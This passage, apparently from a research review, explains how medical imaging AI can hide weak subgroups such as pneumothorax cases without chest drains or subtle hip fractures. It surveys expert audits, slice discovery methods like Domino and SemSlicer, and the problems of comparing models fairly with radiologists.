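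Models do not always do worst on the rarest cases. A second model sorted X-rays of arms and hands into normal and abnormal, with an overall AUC of 0.91. Of the three kinds of abnormality that the radiologist relabelled, metal implants were the rarest, at 11% of abnormal cases, but the model did best on them, with an AUC of 0.98. Metal is very bright on an X-ray, so it is hard to miss. Degenerative joint disease was the most common, at 43%, and the model did worst on it, with an AUC of 0.76. It is harder to see, and only 60% of these cases had originally been labelled abnormal, compared with 92% of fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists leave unimportant findings out of routine reports. If so, poor labels will often affect the groups that matter least, and they think the model's weakness on degenerative joint disease would do little harm.

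These results cannot separate the causes, because subtle findings are often also badly labelled. The 2020 version therefore includes a controlled experiment on CIFAR-100, a standard set of 60,000 photographs in 20 broad classes, each containing five narrower kinds. The researchers trained a model on the broad labels only, then repeated the training after either removing three quarters of the pictures of one kind or giving a quarter of them random wrong labels.

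| Training data | Dolphins | All marine mammals | Mountains | Mountains' broad class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | 69% | 90% | 87% |
| Three quarters of the kind removed | 64% | 65% | 71% | 82% |
| A quarter of the kind mislabelled | 73% | 67% | 73% | 82% |

Each change lowered accuracy on the altered kind of picture by between 5 and 19 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on its broad class by no more than 5. This is good evidence that rarity and poor labels can each cause a hidden weakness, although the researchers altered only two kinds of picture. The evidence that subtle features and spurious cues can also cause one is observational.

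Even with unchanged data, accuracy on the worst narrow kind of case was sometimes more than 30 points below accuracy on its broad class as a whole. To check that this was not due to chance, the researchers shuffled the narrow labels within each class, and the variance in accuracy between kinds fell by an average of 66%.

### A first attempt at automatic sorting

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested whether a simple algorithm could have found these groups without a radiologist. They applied *k-means clustering* to the numbers that the model computes just before it gives its answer. This method divides cases into a chosen number of clusters so that each case is close to the centre of its own cluster. They tried two to five clusters and compared a cluster that had many errors with one that had few.

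This worked well on the chest X-rays, where only 17% of the pneumothorax cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A radiologist comparing the two would probably have spotted the difference. The method failed on the bone X-rays because the clusters were too similar. Metal implants made up 29% of one and 26% of the other, and degenerative disease 12% and 8%, even though the model's performance on these two groups was very different.

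The researchers knew which groups they were looking for. An auditor who did not would have had to inspect both the useful and the useless clusters to tell them apart. Researchers have since developed more advanced algorithms.

### Choosing which groups to label

Nobody can label every difference between cases. One well-known set of skin images has more than 2,000 diagnostic categories, but these leave out some visual differences that matter, such as whether a surgeon has drawn on the skin. In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon suggest concentrating on "subsets of concern", meaning groups of cases where a model is likely to do badly and a mistake would be dangerous.

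Their example is a rare, aggressive cancer for which any delay is disastrous. Doctors train hard to recognise it and are quick to suspect it. An AI has been trained on few examples, and its training did not treat missing this cancer as worse than missing an ordinary tumour.

Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon propose that professional bodies list the groups for each task and that regulators ask for results on each subset of concern. For example, the maker of a pneumothorax detector would have to report results for patients without drains, and could oversample these patients if the test set contained too few. Auditors would add to the list any new group on which they found that the system performed poorly.

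Their standard for safety is human-level performance on the whole task and in each subset, which is close to non-inferiority in every subdomain. They accept that testing before a system is on the market will always miss some groups, and that it cannot replace randomised trials for the riskiest systems.

### The hip-fracture system against radiologists

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) later evaluated the hip-fracture model much more fully in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*. They compared it with five radiologists on 400 X-rays from emergency patients, half of which showed a fracture. The radiologists could answer "definitely fracture", "no fracture" or one of two uncertain options, and only "definitely fracture" counted as a positive. The model's AUC was 0.994. The radiologists' was 0.969, calculated by a method that avoids understating the average radiologist's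 performance.

At the threshold the developers had chosen, the model caught 95.5% of fractures and correctly cleared 99.5% of healthy hips. The researchers then ran it on 81 hips from Stanford University's hospital in California. The AUC barely changed, at 0.980, but at the same threshold the model caught only 75% of fractures. That drop is too large to be explained by chance, even with only 40 fractures in the sample.

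The researchers could not explain why sensitivity fell while the AUC stayed high, but this can happen because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If fractures score lower at a new hospital but still score above nearly all the healthy hips, the AUC stays high while many fractures fall below the threshold. To catch more than 95% of the Stanford fractures, the researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001, and specificity fell to 87.8%. They chose the new threshold using the same 81 hips, so it would probably do somewhat worse on others. A hospital that adopts such a system needs to check the threshold on its own patients, even if the published AUC is high.

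The manuscript in Oakden-Rayner's thesis compares the model with radiologists group by group, which few audits do. The model's AUC was higher than the radiologists' in 14 of 15 groups. The table shows five of them.

| Group | Hips or fractures | Model's AUC | Radiologists' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hips | 400 | 0.994 | 0.969 |
| Subtle fractures | 9 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Mildly displaced fractures | 61 | 0.998 | 0.969 |
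| Severely displaced fractures | 74 | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| Cervical fractures | 23 | 0.984 | 0.982 |
| Patients over 80 | 225 | 0.988 | 0.967 |

The exception was subtle fractures, as the earlier audit would suggest. But nine fractures are far too few to show whether the model is worse than people at finding them. If subtle fractures make up 6% of all hip fractures, as in the earlier audit, and 14% of emergency hip X-rays show a fracture, a hospital would need about 12,000 X-rays to collect 100 subtle fractures. Oddly, the radiologists scored lower on severely displaced fractures than on subtle ones, which should be much harder to see. It would be unwise to base a decision on any single row.

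Subtle fractures matter because up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture get no diagnosis from the first X-ray and need further scans. Some developers now treat finding these fractures as a separate task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues evaluated a model specifically for femoral-neck fractures in which the bone has not moved, in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning System* (2025). The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *AI model on par with experts in finding femoral-neck fractures* that another system, OccuNet, beat radiologists and emergency doctors at finding femoral-neck fractures that the first X-ray did not clearly show.

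The OccuNet comparison probably favours the AI, because the researchers selected fractures that were not obvious on the first X-ray and were later confirmed by CT or MRI. Ordinary practice also includes subtle fractures that doctors recognise straight away. Still, one model's poor performance on a group of cases need not be a lasting weakness of AI.

### What the errors had in common

The group comparisons used categories that the researchers chose in advance. For the error audit, a radiologist reviewed all ten of the model's mistakes on the 400 hips and noticed that several involved abnormal bones. The radiologist then searched the whole set and found six such hips, some with Paget's disease, which disturbs the structure of bone, and others with a badly deformed joint. The model got three of the six wrong, including its only false alarm in the test. Its error rate on these hips was 50%,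 compared with 2.5% overall.

With six cases, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Even 12% may be too high, because the auditor picked out this group because it contained errors. The researchers treated the finding as a lead to check on more patients rather than as a statistical result, which seems right.

The review also found that the model had missed a fracture in which the bone had clearly moved, a mistake that would be surprising from a radiologist. The model's AUC for moderately and severely displaced fractures was 1.000, but that does not rule out such a mistake, because a fracture can score higher than every healthy hip and still fall below the threshold.

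The researchers looked for an explanation using heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. The maps often highlighted the inner edge of the bone, where radiologists also look, but almost never the outer edge, even when the fracture was obvious there. In the missed case, the displaced fragments formed a smooth curve along the inner edge, which may have led the model to classify the hip as intact. The researchers call this explanation speculative, and heat maps are unreliable guides to how a model works.

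The researchers excluded 18,981 of the hospital's 69,344 hip images (27%) because they contained metal from earlier surgery. The hospital treats only patients over 16, so the test included no younger patients. The model can recognise metal implants and set those cases aside, so a hospital could use it for the rest, but the results don't support replacing radiologists with it for children or for hips with implants.

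### The medical algorithmic audit

The hip-fracture audit followed the procedure in *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), which was adapted from a general framework for auditing AI. The procedure is meant to find the worst mistake a system could make, rather than the best performance it can achieve. It has five steps, and either the developer or the hospital can carry it out.

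1. **Scoping.** The auditor writes down what the system is for and what benefit it should bring. The hip-fracture system was supposed to find fractures in emergency patients so that they reached a ward and an operating theatre sooner.
2. **Mapping.** The auditor traces a patient's path through the hospital, lists what could go wrong and ranks the risks by how severe each failure would be, how often it might happen and how likely staff are to catch it in time. The hip-fracture auditors scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4. They left out the third score because staff could not easily catch most of the failures, so nearly all of them would have scored the same.
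3. **Collecting materials.** The auditor gathers test data, descriptions of the training data, earlier evaluations and, if possible, the model itself. A way to submit new cases and see the answers is usually enough.
4. **Testing.** The auditor reviews the errors and then measures performance by patient group, by clinically important type of case and by any new group that the errors suggest. The auditor may also alter the inputs to try to make the system fail. Researchers who did this with a Covid-19 detector found that the markers showing left and right on a chest X-ray could mislead it.
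5. **Reflection.** The auditor decides what to do about the risks. A developer can retrain the model, move the threshold or narrow the intended use. A hospital can add human checks, keep some patients away from the system or stop using it.

The ranking in the second step helps an auditor decide which groups are worth labelling. It is subjective, and Liu and colleagues warn against using it as a pass mark.

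For hips with deformed bones, the audit recommended further monitoring and, if the problem proved real, excluding such patients, which would amount to a hand-off rule. Liu and colleagues raise the ethical concern that handling some groups differently could leave them with worse care. That depends on whether the people who take over those cases are better at them than the system.

Hospitals can also agree in advance on a "hard stop", a minimum level of performance below which they withdraw the system immediately. A separate minimum for each important subdomain would be safer than one overall minimum.

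### Audits by patient group

Groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity are often the easiest to test because medical records may already contain this information. The hip-fracture model had a higher AUC than the radiologists for both sexes and in all four age bands. The researchers could not test it by ethnicity because they had no access to that data.

In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues studied models trained on large public collections of chest X-rays. They measured *underdiagnosis*, or how often the models labelled sick patients as healthy. This error is particularly dangerous in a system used to decide who needs a doctor's attention. Underdiagnosis was more common among women, Black and Hispanic patients, young patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rates were even higher for some combinations, such as Hispanic women, and an audit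 of one attribute at a time could have missed this.

The study is good evidence that the models performed worse for some groups than for others, but it does not show that radiologists would have done better for those groups. The labels used as correct answers came largely from radiologists' own reports, so if radiologists had overlooked disease in the same patients, the labels would not have shown those errors.

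An audit can fail entirely if the labels are flawed. A paper in Oakden-Rayner's thesis discusses the work of Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), who found racial bias in a program used to manage patients' health. Even fully understanding how the program worked would not have revealed the bias, because the fault lay in what its developers had built it to predict. The program predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for need, but less money had been spent on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill. An audit that compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the program's scores with patients' health.

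The models in these audits date from 2021 or earlier. The *ClinEdge* test suggests that current systems can still fail on unusual cases, but its 32 cases are too few to compare patient groups.

### A model that held up

A model can avoid hidden stratification. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) repeated the pneumothorax test on a commercial model that detects a wide range of findings on chest X-rays. Three specialist chest radiologists labelled 2,557 cases. The model's AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, the more dangerous kind, in which pressure builds up in the chest.

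Seah and colleagues compared the model's performance overall and in several groups, including patients with and without drains, patients with broken ribs and patients who were not upright for the X-ray. Performance in every group was non-inferior to overall performance. One plausible reason is that a model trained to identify many findings separately is less likely to use one as a clue to another, although the study did not test this.

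Seah and colleagues set a generous margin, counting a difference in AUC as clinically significant only if it exceeded 0.05. Judging by its overall AUC for simple pneumothorax, the model ranked a random healthy patient above a random sick one 1.9% of the time. A group in which this happened 6.9% of the time, more than three times as often, would still have been within the margin.

Harrison.ai, the company behind the model, also presents the study on its website as evidence for its products, but one of the study's authors, Oakden-Rayner, helped to discover the original failure. The result is encouraging for this model and these groups, and an independent replication would strengthen it.

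### The missing human baseline

Most of these audits compare a model's results for one group of patients with its average or with its results for another group. These comparisons help find groups for which the model may perform poorly, but they can mislead anyone deciding whether it should replace people.

A model can still be better than people in a group where it does worse than its own average. The hip-fracture model did slightly worse on patients over 80 than overall, but so did the radiologists, and the model still did better than they did. An audit that compares a model only with its own average can also miss a group where people are better. A model that is 90% accurate in every group would pass such an audit even if people were 97% accurate in one of them.

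An auditor cannot assume that people and AI find the same cases hard. Liu and colleagues report that 60% to 70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception. For example, a radiologist may not search the whole image, or may stop looking after finding one abnormality. An AI system does not make those mistakes, but it may rely on a chest drain visible in the image instead of signs of the disease itself.

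Hospitals seldom have the figures needed to check whether an AI system is better than their staff on every kind of case. In the UK, the national screening programmes for breast cancer and diabetic eye disease monitor how accurately their staff read images. For most other clinical tasks, nobody routinely records how often people get the answer right, either overall or on each kind of case.

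## Automated search for weak slices

Slice discovery methods automate much of the search that experts otherwise do by hand. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried an early example, k-means clustering, on chest X-rays. Newer methods find more weak groups and can suggest a description of each, but they still miss many.

### The slice discovery problem

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, define the problem formally. Let X be a case, Y its correct answer and h(X) the model's answer. Let S be 1 if the case belongs to a certain slice and 0 if it doesn't, and let ℓ be a score that is higher when the model does better. The model is weak on the slice if

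E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 1] < E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 0] − ε

This means the model's average score is more than ε lower inside the slice than outside it. Eyuboglu and colleagues mostly measure accuracy and set ε at 10 percentage points. The slice in the worked example qualifies because the AI was 70% accurate inside it and 96% accurate outside, a gap of 26 points.

The slice must also be *coherent*, meaning that its cases share something an expert would recognise, such as the absence of a chest drain. Otherwise the problem would be trivial, because an auditor could collect all the model's errors and call them a slice.

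A slice discovery method returns several rules, each of which selects some of the cases. The method succeeds if, for every weak slice, there is at least one rule for which the share of selected cases that belong to the slice exceeds a threshold, β. This standard is lenient. In the worked example, a rule that selected only 10 of the 400 weak cases, and no other cases, would pass, but the auditor would still have to work out which other cases belong with them.

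### How Domino works

The paper's method, also called Domino, first converts each case into a list of numbers, or *embedding*, so that cases with similar content get similar numbers. It does this with a separate network trained on images paired with text, such as captions or radiologists' reports. The network can also embed phrases, and it gives an image and the words that describe it similar embeddings.

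Domino then sorts the cases with a *mixture model*, which treats each case as a member of one of several hidden groups. Each group has its own typical content, its own mix of correct answers and its own mix of answers from the audited model. For each case, Domino computes

Σⱼ P(group j) × P(content | j) × P(correct answer | j)^γ × P(model's answer | j)^γ

and it adjusts the groups until these values are as high as possible over the whole dataset. The setting γ controls how much errors matter. If γ is 0, the last two factors equal 1 and Domino sorts by content alone. If γ is very large, it groups cases with the same kind of error even when they look nothing alike. A value in between can produce a group such as collapsed lungs without a drain that the model called healthy.

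To describe a group, Domino averages the embeddings of its cases and subtracts the average for the group's most common class, which leaves what sets the group apart from that class. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the result.

The method uses only the audited model's answers, so a hospital could apply it to a commercial product without access to the model's internals. However, the hospital would need the correct answer for every case.

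### Tests with planted weaknesses

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's failures, so Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings, each with a model that had at least one known weak slice. The settings used photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They created the weak slices by making one kind of case rare, adding a misleading correlation like the one between collapsed lungs and chest drains, or giving some cases wrong labels. They did not test subtle features, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list as another cause of weak slices.

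A trained model may have weaknesses besides the planted one, and a method that found those instead would get no credit. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also used simulated models, whose other errors were random.

Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. On photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the cause of the weakness. The right phrase was in its top ten about half the time.

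These results are impressive for such a hard search, but Domino still missed nearly two thirds of the weaknesses, and in a real audit nobody would know which ones. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give people "a false sense of security", and they advise using these tools alongside ordinary tests on accurately labelled, representative data.

Domino's clustering also did worse than a very simple method when a misleading correlation caused the model's errors. The simple method sorts cases only by the correct answer and the model's answer, which puts all the missed cases in one group. A radiologist reviewing missed collapsed lungs does much the same thing, and this is how Oakden-Rayner and colleagues noticed the chest drains.

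### Whether people draw the right conclusion

A group of pictures is of little use until somebody works out what they have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could do this correctly. They trained a model to recognise objects in photographs and chose five of the objects: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They then produced 60 slices of photographs in which the model often missed the object. Twenty came from Domino, 20 came from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and 20 were random samples of the model's errors, used as a baseline.

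The participants were 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. Each looked at 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they saw 20 photographs and wrote down what kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on. Three people saw each slice, and together the participants wrote 180 hypotheses.

To check a hypothesis, the researchers looked for other photographs that fitted the description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted the hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than on all photographs of that object. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

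| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Photographs that fitted the hypothesis (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino helped, but about a quarter of the hypotheses it led to were wrong. People also often disagreed about what they saw. All three viewers gave the same description for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%.

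Coherent slices were no more likely to lead to correct hypotheses. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from the two methods. Earlier researchers had often treated coherence as a sign that a method had found a real weakness.

Johnson and colleagues attribute this to how the methods choose cases. Suppose a model misses 5% of stop signs in any weather, and a dataset includes 1,000 photographs of stop signs in snow. The model will miss about 50 of them. A method that looks for similar-looking errors may return 20 of those 50, so the auditor sees only missed signs. The model gets 95% of snowy signs right, the same as in other weather, but the auditor could easily conclude that it fails in snow.

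The study was small and used photographs of everyday objects, such as broccoli. A radiologist might describe a slice of X-rays better than a student describes those photographs, but would still see only the cases that the method selected.

### Collecting every case that fits

The remedy is to test the description by collecting all the cases that fit it, including those the model got right, and measuring the model's performance on them. Finding those cases by hand would mean reading the whole dataset. Searching for keywords is faster but unreliable. In one set of hotel reviews, a search for the word "location" found only 6% of the reviews that discussed the hotel's location.

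*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to read the cases instead. The auditor gives its tool, SemSlicer, a word or phrase such as "Muslim". SemSlicer turns this into a yes-or-no question, which a powerful language model answers for a few examples. A cheaper model then uses those examples to answer the question for every case in the dataset. The cases with a "yes" make up the slice, and an ordinary statistical test compares the audited model's accuracy on the slice with its overall accuracy.

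A test of SemSlicer used 26 slices whose membership was already known, from four collections of text. The audited models were significantly worse than average on seven of them. SemSlicer's most accurate automatic version identified all seven and raised one false alarm. Sorting 6,000 comments took about 13 minutes and cost $1.70 per slice, compared with an estimated $432 for human labor.

SemSlicer caught all seven weak slices even though the slices it built were far from perfect. They averaged 72%, with a low of 30%, on a measure that rewards including the right cases and penalizes including wrong ones. Some of the apparent mistakes were errors in the human labels. But seven weak slices is a small sample, and a tool that catches only two thirds of such slices would still catch all seven about 6% of the time.

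Yang and colleagues present SemSlicer as a complement to slice discovery, which produces hypotheses that SemSlicer can test. Combining them makes sense as long as the test uses new cases, not the errors that led to the hypothesis.

The tool works only on text. *GH-ESD* (2025) applies a similar idea to images. It proposes hypotheses about a model's failures and uses a vision-language model to check them against particular parts of each image. It also introduces a test set of weak slices that experts found among the real failures of several models, which should be more realistic than planted weaknesses.

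### Searching for coherence directly

Domino doesn't measure coherence directly and relies on clustering to produce it. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a direct measure that doesn't require anyone to label slices beforehand. Each case is linked to its nearest neighbours, the cases most similar to it. The *manifold compactness* of a slice is the average number of a case's nearest neighbours that are also in the slice. If a slice contains only photographs taken at night, most of their nearest neighbours will be night photographs in the same slice, so the slice's compactness will be high.

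Their method gives each case i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and chooses the weights that maximise

Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

Here lᵢ is the model's loss on case i, a measure of how wrong it was, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if case j is one of case i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The first sum favours cases with high loss, the second favours cases that are close together, and λ sets the balance. The cases with the highest weights form the slice, and a limit on the total weight keeps it small.

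Yu and colleagues compared this method with three others on 886 settings from the public version of Domino's planted test. For each method, the table shows the average share of its ten most confident selections that belonged to the planted slice.

| Method | Misleading correlation | Rare cases | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
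| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Manifold compactness | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

The new method was better by about 9 to 11 percentage points. It also scored highest on compactness, but that is weak evidence because it was the only method designed to maximise compactness.

The method also found recognisable weaknesses that nobody had planted. In a model that sorted chest X-rays into ill and healthy, the weak slice of healthy patients consisted of X-rays taken from the left side. The model was 63% accurate on this slice, compared with 91% on healthy patients overall. In a system for detecting pedestrians in driving scenes, the weak slice consisted of scenes at night. Both groups would make practical subdomains, because the angle of each X-ray and the time of each driving scene are known.

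These figures cover only the cases the method selected, partly for their errors, so they may exaggerate how badly the model does on side views in general. Yu and colleagues give coherence more weight than error when comparing methods, because people need to understand the slice. Johnson and colleagues' result suggests caution about that weighting, since people can easily describe a slice and still be wrong about the weakness. Measuring the model on all the side-view X-rays would show how badly it does on them.

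### Explaining a gap between men and women

Slice discovery can also help explain a weakness auditors already know about. Several studies found that models for detecting collapsed lungs performed differently for men and women, even when trained on equal numbers of both. Researchers suspected that breast tissue obscured the images, but a test did not support this.

Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, looked for an answer by clustering X-rays from two large public collections. Among X-rays showing a collapsed lung, chest drains were more common than average in the slice where the model did best and less common in the slice where it did worst. Men and women also differed in how often they had drains. In one collection, 49.5% of men with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 42.8% of women. In the other, drains were about equally common among men and women with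 the condition, but among patients without it, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had one.

To test this explanation, the researchers chose test patients so that drains were equally common in men and women, and the difference in AUC was no longer significant. An audit by sex alone would have found the gap but not its cause, and might have led a hospital to treat women differently when it was more relevant whether the patient had a drain.

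They applied the same method to atelectasis, in which part of a lung collapses, and found what seems to be a new misleading cue. The table shows how often heart monitor cables appeared in samples of 100 X-rays from each slice.

| Patients | Slice where the model did best | Slice where it did worst |
|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
| Without atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

The pattern strongly suggests that the model treated cables as a sign of the disease. The evidence is less complete than for chest drains, because the researchers, who are not radiologists, labelled the cables themselves and did not repeat the test with cables balanced between the groups. But they found the pattern by labelling only 400 images, far fewer than a full audit would require.

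Olesen and colleagues clustered the audited model's own internal numbers, whereas Domino uses a separate network. Researchers disagree about which is better. In Domino's tests on photographs with planted weaknesses, separate networks did nearly 15 points better at finding weaknesses in trained models, though the advantage was much smaller for misleading correlations. *CB-SLICE* (2026) argues that descriptions from a separate network may have little to do with how the audited model reaches its answers. Its method works with models that represent a case through human-readable concepts, so the explanation comes from the model itself. A hospital may have to use a separate network, because the maker of a commercial system may not let it see the system's internal workings.

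### Maps of language models' weaknesses

A language model can do so many kinds of work that even listing them is difficult. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds the list automatically from a benchmark. A language model first writes a short description of the skill each question requires. The method then groups questions that require similar skills and keeps dividing each group until it reaches single questions. Finally, the language model names each group. The result is a tree with broad skills at the top and narrower ones further down.

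On a mathematics benchmark, for example, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of geometry questions that required trigonometry. The model is out of date, but the method works with any model whose results on individual questions are available.

EvalTree finds weaknesses by starting at the top of the tree and testing whether accuracy in each group is significantly below a threshold the user chooses. With a threshold of 60%, a score of 45% on 100 questions would fail the test, but the same score on 20 questions would not, because it could easily be bad luck. EvalTree reports a group as weak only if all its sufficiently large subgroups also fail the test. So if a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at arithmetic, the report will name abstract algebra and not algebra as a whole.

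EvalTree recovered planted weaknesses better than earlier methods did. There is also good evidence that the weaknesses it found in real models were genuine. Training a model on questions written to address them raised its accuracy on the mathematics benchmark 2.5 times as much as training it on general mathematics questions did.

Zeng and colleagues do not correct for the many tests on each tree, so some of the weaknesses they report will be false alarms, and someone has to retest them. The tree also covers only the skills in the benchmark, which is a more serious limitation when deciding whether to automate a job. An organisation could instead build a tree from a sample of its own work, which would also show how common each kind of task is.

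### When a better model does worse on much of the data

Choosing the model with the best average can also go wrong when an organisation uses it in a new place. Researchers have often found that models that are more accurate on familiar data tend to be more accurate on new data, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that models that do better on familiar data can do worse on a large part of the new data.

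They trained hundreds or thousands of models for each task, up to 4,200, and recorded which of the new cases each model got right. Their method, OODSelect, then searched for a subset of the new cases on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy. It measured this with the correlation between the two accuracies, which runs from −1 to 1 and is negative on such a subset. They repeated the search for different subset sizes, and the table shows the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

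| Task and new data | New cases | Largest subset, as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in sketches | 3,929 | 6% |
| Recognising animals at a new camera site | 6,122 | 25% |
| Finding tumours in tissue, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 25% |
| Recognising objects in a new photo collection | 2,656 | 30% |
| Finding tumours in tissue, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 40% |
| Detecting toxic comments about other groups of people | 52,823 | 50% |
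| Detecting any abnormality on chest X-rays from a new hospital | 71,433 | 75% |

*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article by Jarvis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The evidence in the table is weaker than that. The 6 percent comes from the task with the smallest subset, and the 75 percent from the task with the largest. A correlation of −0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation between models, so the best model on familiar data would usually do somewhat worse than average on the subset without being the worst. In some smaller subsets the correlation was as low as −0.9, and there the best model would be near the bottom.

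Over all the new chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86, so choosing the most accurate model seemed safe. In a subset of 55,000, about three quarters of the total, the correlation was −0.60. Overall accuracy can still rise if better models do slightly worse on this subset but much better on the remaining quarter. Models that improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs and on those whose heart or central chest appeared enlarged.

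A method that searches for negative correlations might find them by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets using one set of models and measured the correlation on others. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The cases that the most models got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the method had not simply selected the hardest cases. The effect was weaker but still present when the two sets of models had different designs.

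It is less clear whether general-purpose systems have the same problem. When the researchers tested models that handle both images and language, without training them for the tasks, the correlations on the chosen subsets were all positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. They caution that this does not show the models are robust, because the models may have been trained on these public datasets, or both sets of data may be equally unlike their training data.

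The subsets are also hard to use in practice, because OODSelect picks individual cases based on the models' results on them and provides no rule for recognising similar cases in new patients. Attempts to describe the subsets with language models gave inconsistent results. The study gives hospitals a good reason to test a system on each important kind of patient they treat, but they cannot use it to decide which patients to keep for radiologists.

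### Searching for cases where people do better

Like most of the expert audits, these tools compare a model with its own average or with other models, not with people. Suppose an AI has an average error rate of 5%, and consider three groups of cases.

| Group | AI's error rate | People's error rate | Difference | Worse than the AI's average? | Worse than people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred images | 30% | 40% | −10 points | Yes | No |
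| Unusual anatomy | 30% | 10% | +20 points | Yes | Yes |
| A sign that people rarely miss | 5% | 1% | +4 points | No | Yes |

An ordinary search would flag the blurred images, though if anything the AI should replace people there. It would not flag the sign, which people rarely miss.

One solution is to replace the model's loss on each case with the difference between its loss and the human loss on the same case:

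dᵢ = (AI's loss on case i) − (people's loss on case i)

The search then looks for coherent slices where the average d is above zero, or above the chosen non-inferiority margin. The manifold compactness method could easily be adapted to use d in place of the losses it takes as input. Domino's mixture model could include people's answers as another feature of each group.

No published slice discovery method appears to do this, so the proposal is an inference from how existing methods work. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) comes closest. It divides cases into subsets within which a chosen set of algorithms can no longer usefully tell the cases apart, then checks whether people can. In one visual task, people did worse than the best algorithms on average, but their relative performance differed substantially between two of these subsets. In one subset, people recognised negative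 cases that all five algorithms had wrongly classified as positive. An X-ray task showed a similar pattern.

That is direct evidence that people can do worse on average and still be useful on a group of cases identified in advance. But the groups come from the algorithms' predictions, so they need not match any group a doctor would recognise, such as patients without a chest drain. The method also has a different purpose. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), which develops the same approach, asks whether human judgement can improve on the best algorithm an organisation could realistically use. People may add something even where they are less accurate than the AI, if they know things missing from its data.

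Searching for differences in performance between AI and people requires human answers for every case, and most datasets don't include them. Those answers must also be separate from the labels. If the correct answer for an X-ray comes from the radiologist's own report, the radiologist's loss is zero on every case by definition, and the search will find only the AI's errors. The correct answer must come from a better source, such as a later scan, a biopsy or a panel of experts. Ideally, several people would judge each case.

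A cheaper approach is to run an ordinary slice search first, then ask people to judge only the cases in the flagged slices and a random sample of the rest. Only the random sample could reveal groups like the last one in the table, where the AI does as well as usual but people do better.

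## Direct comparisons with people

Most audits lack human answers, which researchers can get by giving people and an AI system the same work and scoring both. The result can depend as much on how the researchers set up the comparison and which people they recruit as on the AI.

### Setting up a fair comparison

The AI and the people should judge the same cases, because otherwise one side may get an easier set. They should also have the same information, and neither side should supply the correct answers. Anyone who marks the answers should not know which ones are the AI's.

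It is hard to give doctors and an AI the same information. Doctors normally talk to the patient and examine them, while a language model usually works from text, so many studies give both the same written summary. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* objects that this makes doctors compete on the AI's "home turf", using notes that other clinicians have already written. This is a good objection to claims that an AI could replace a doctor at the bedside, where collecting the facts is part of the job. It matters much less for work that arrives as text, such as sorting referral letters.

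Letting each side work in its usual way creates the opposite problem. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Google's system AMIE talked to patients at a primary care clinic, and researchers compared its diagnoses and plans with those of the patients' doctors. The doctors had more information than AMIE, including a transcript and summary of AMIE's conversation with the patient. AMIE may therefore have contributed to the doctors' success.

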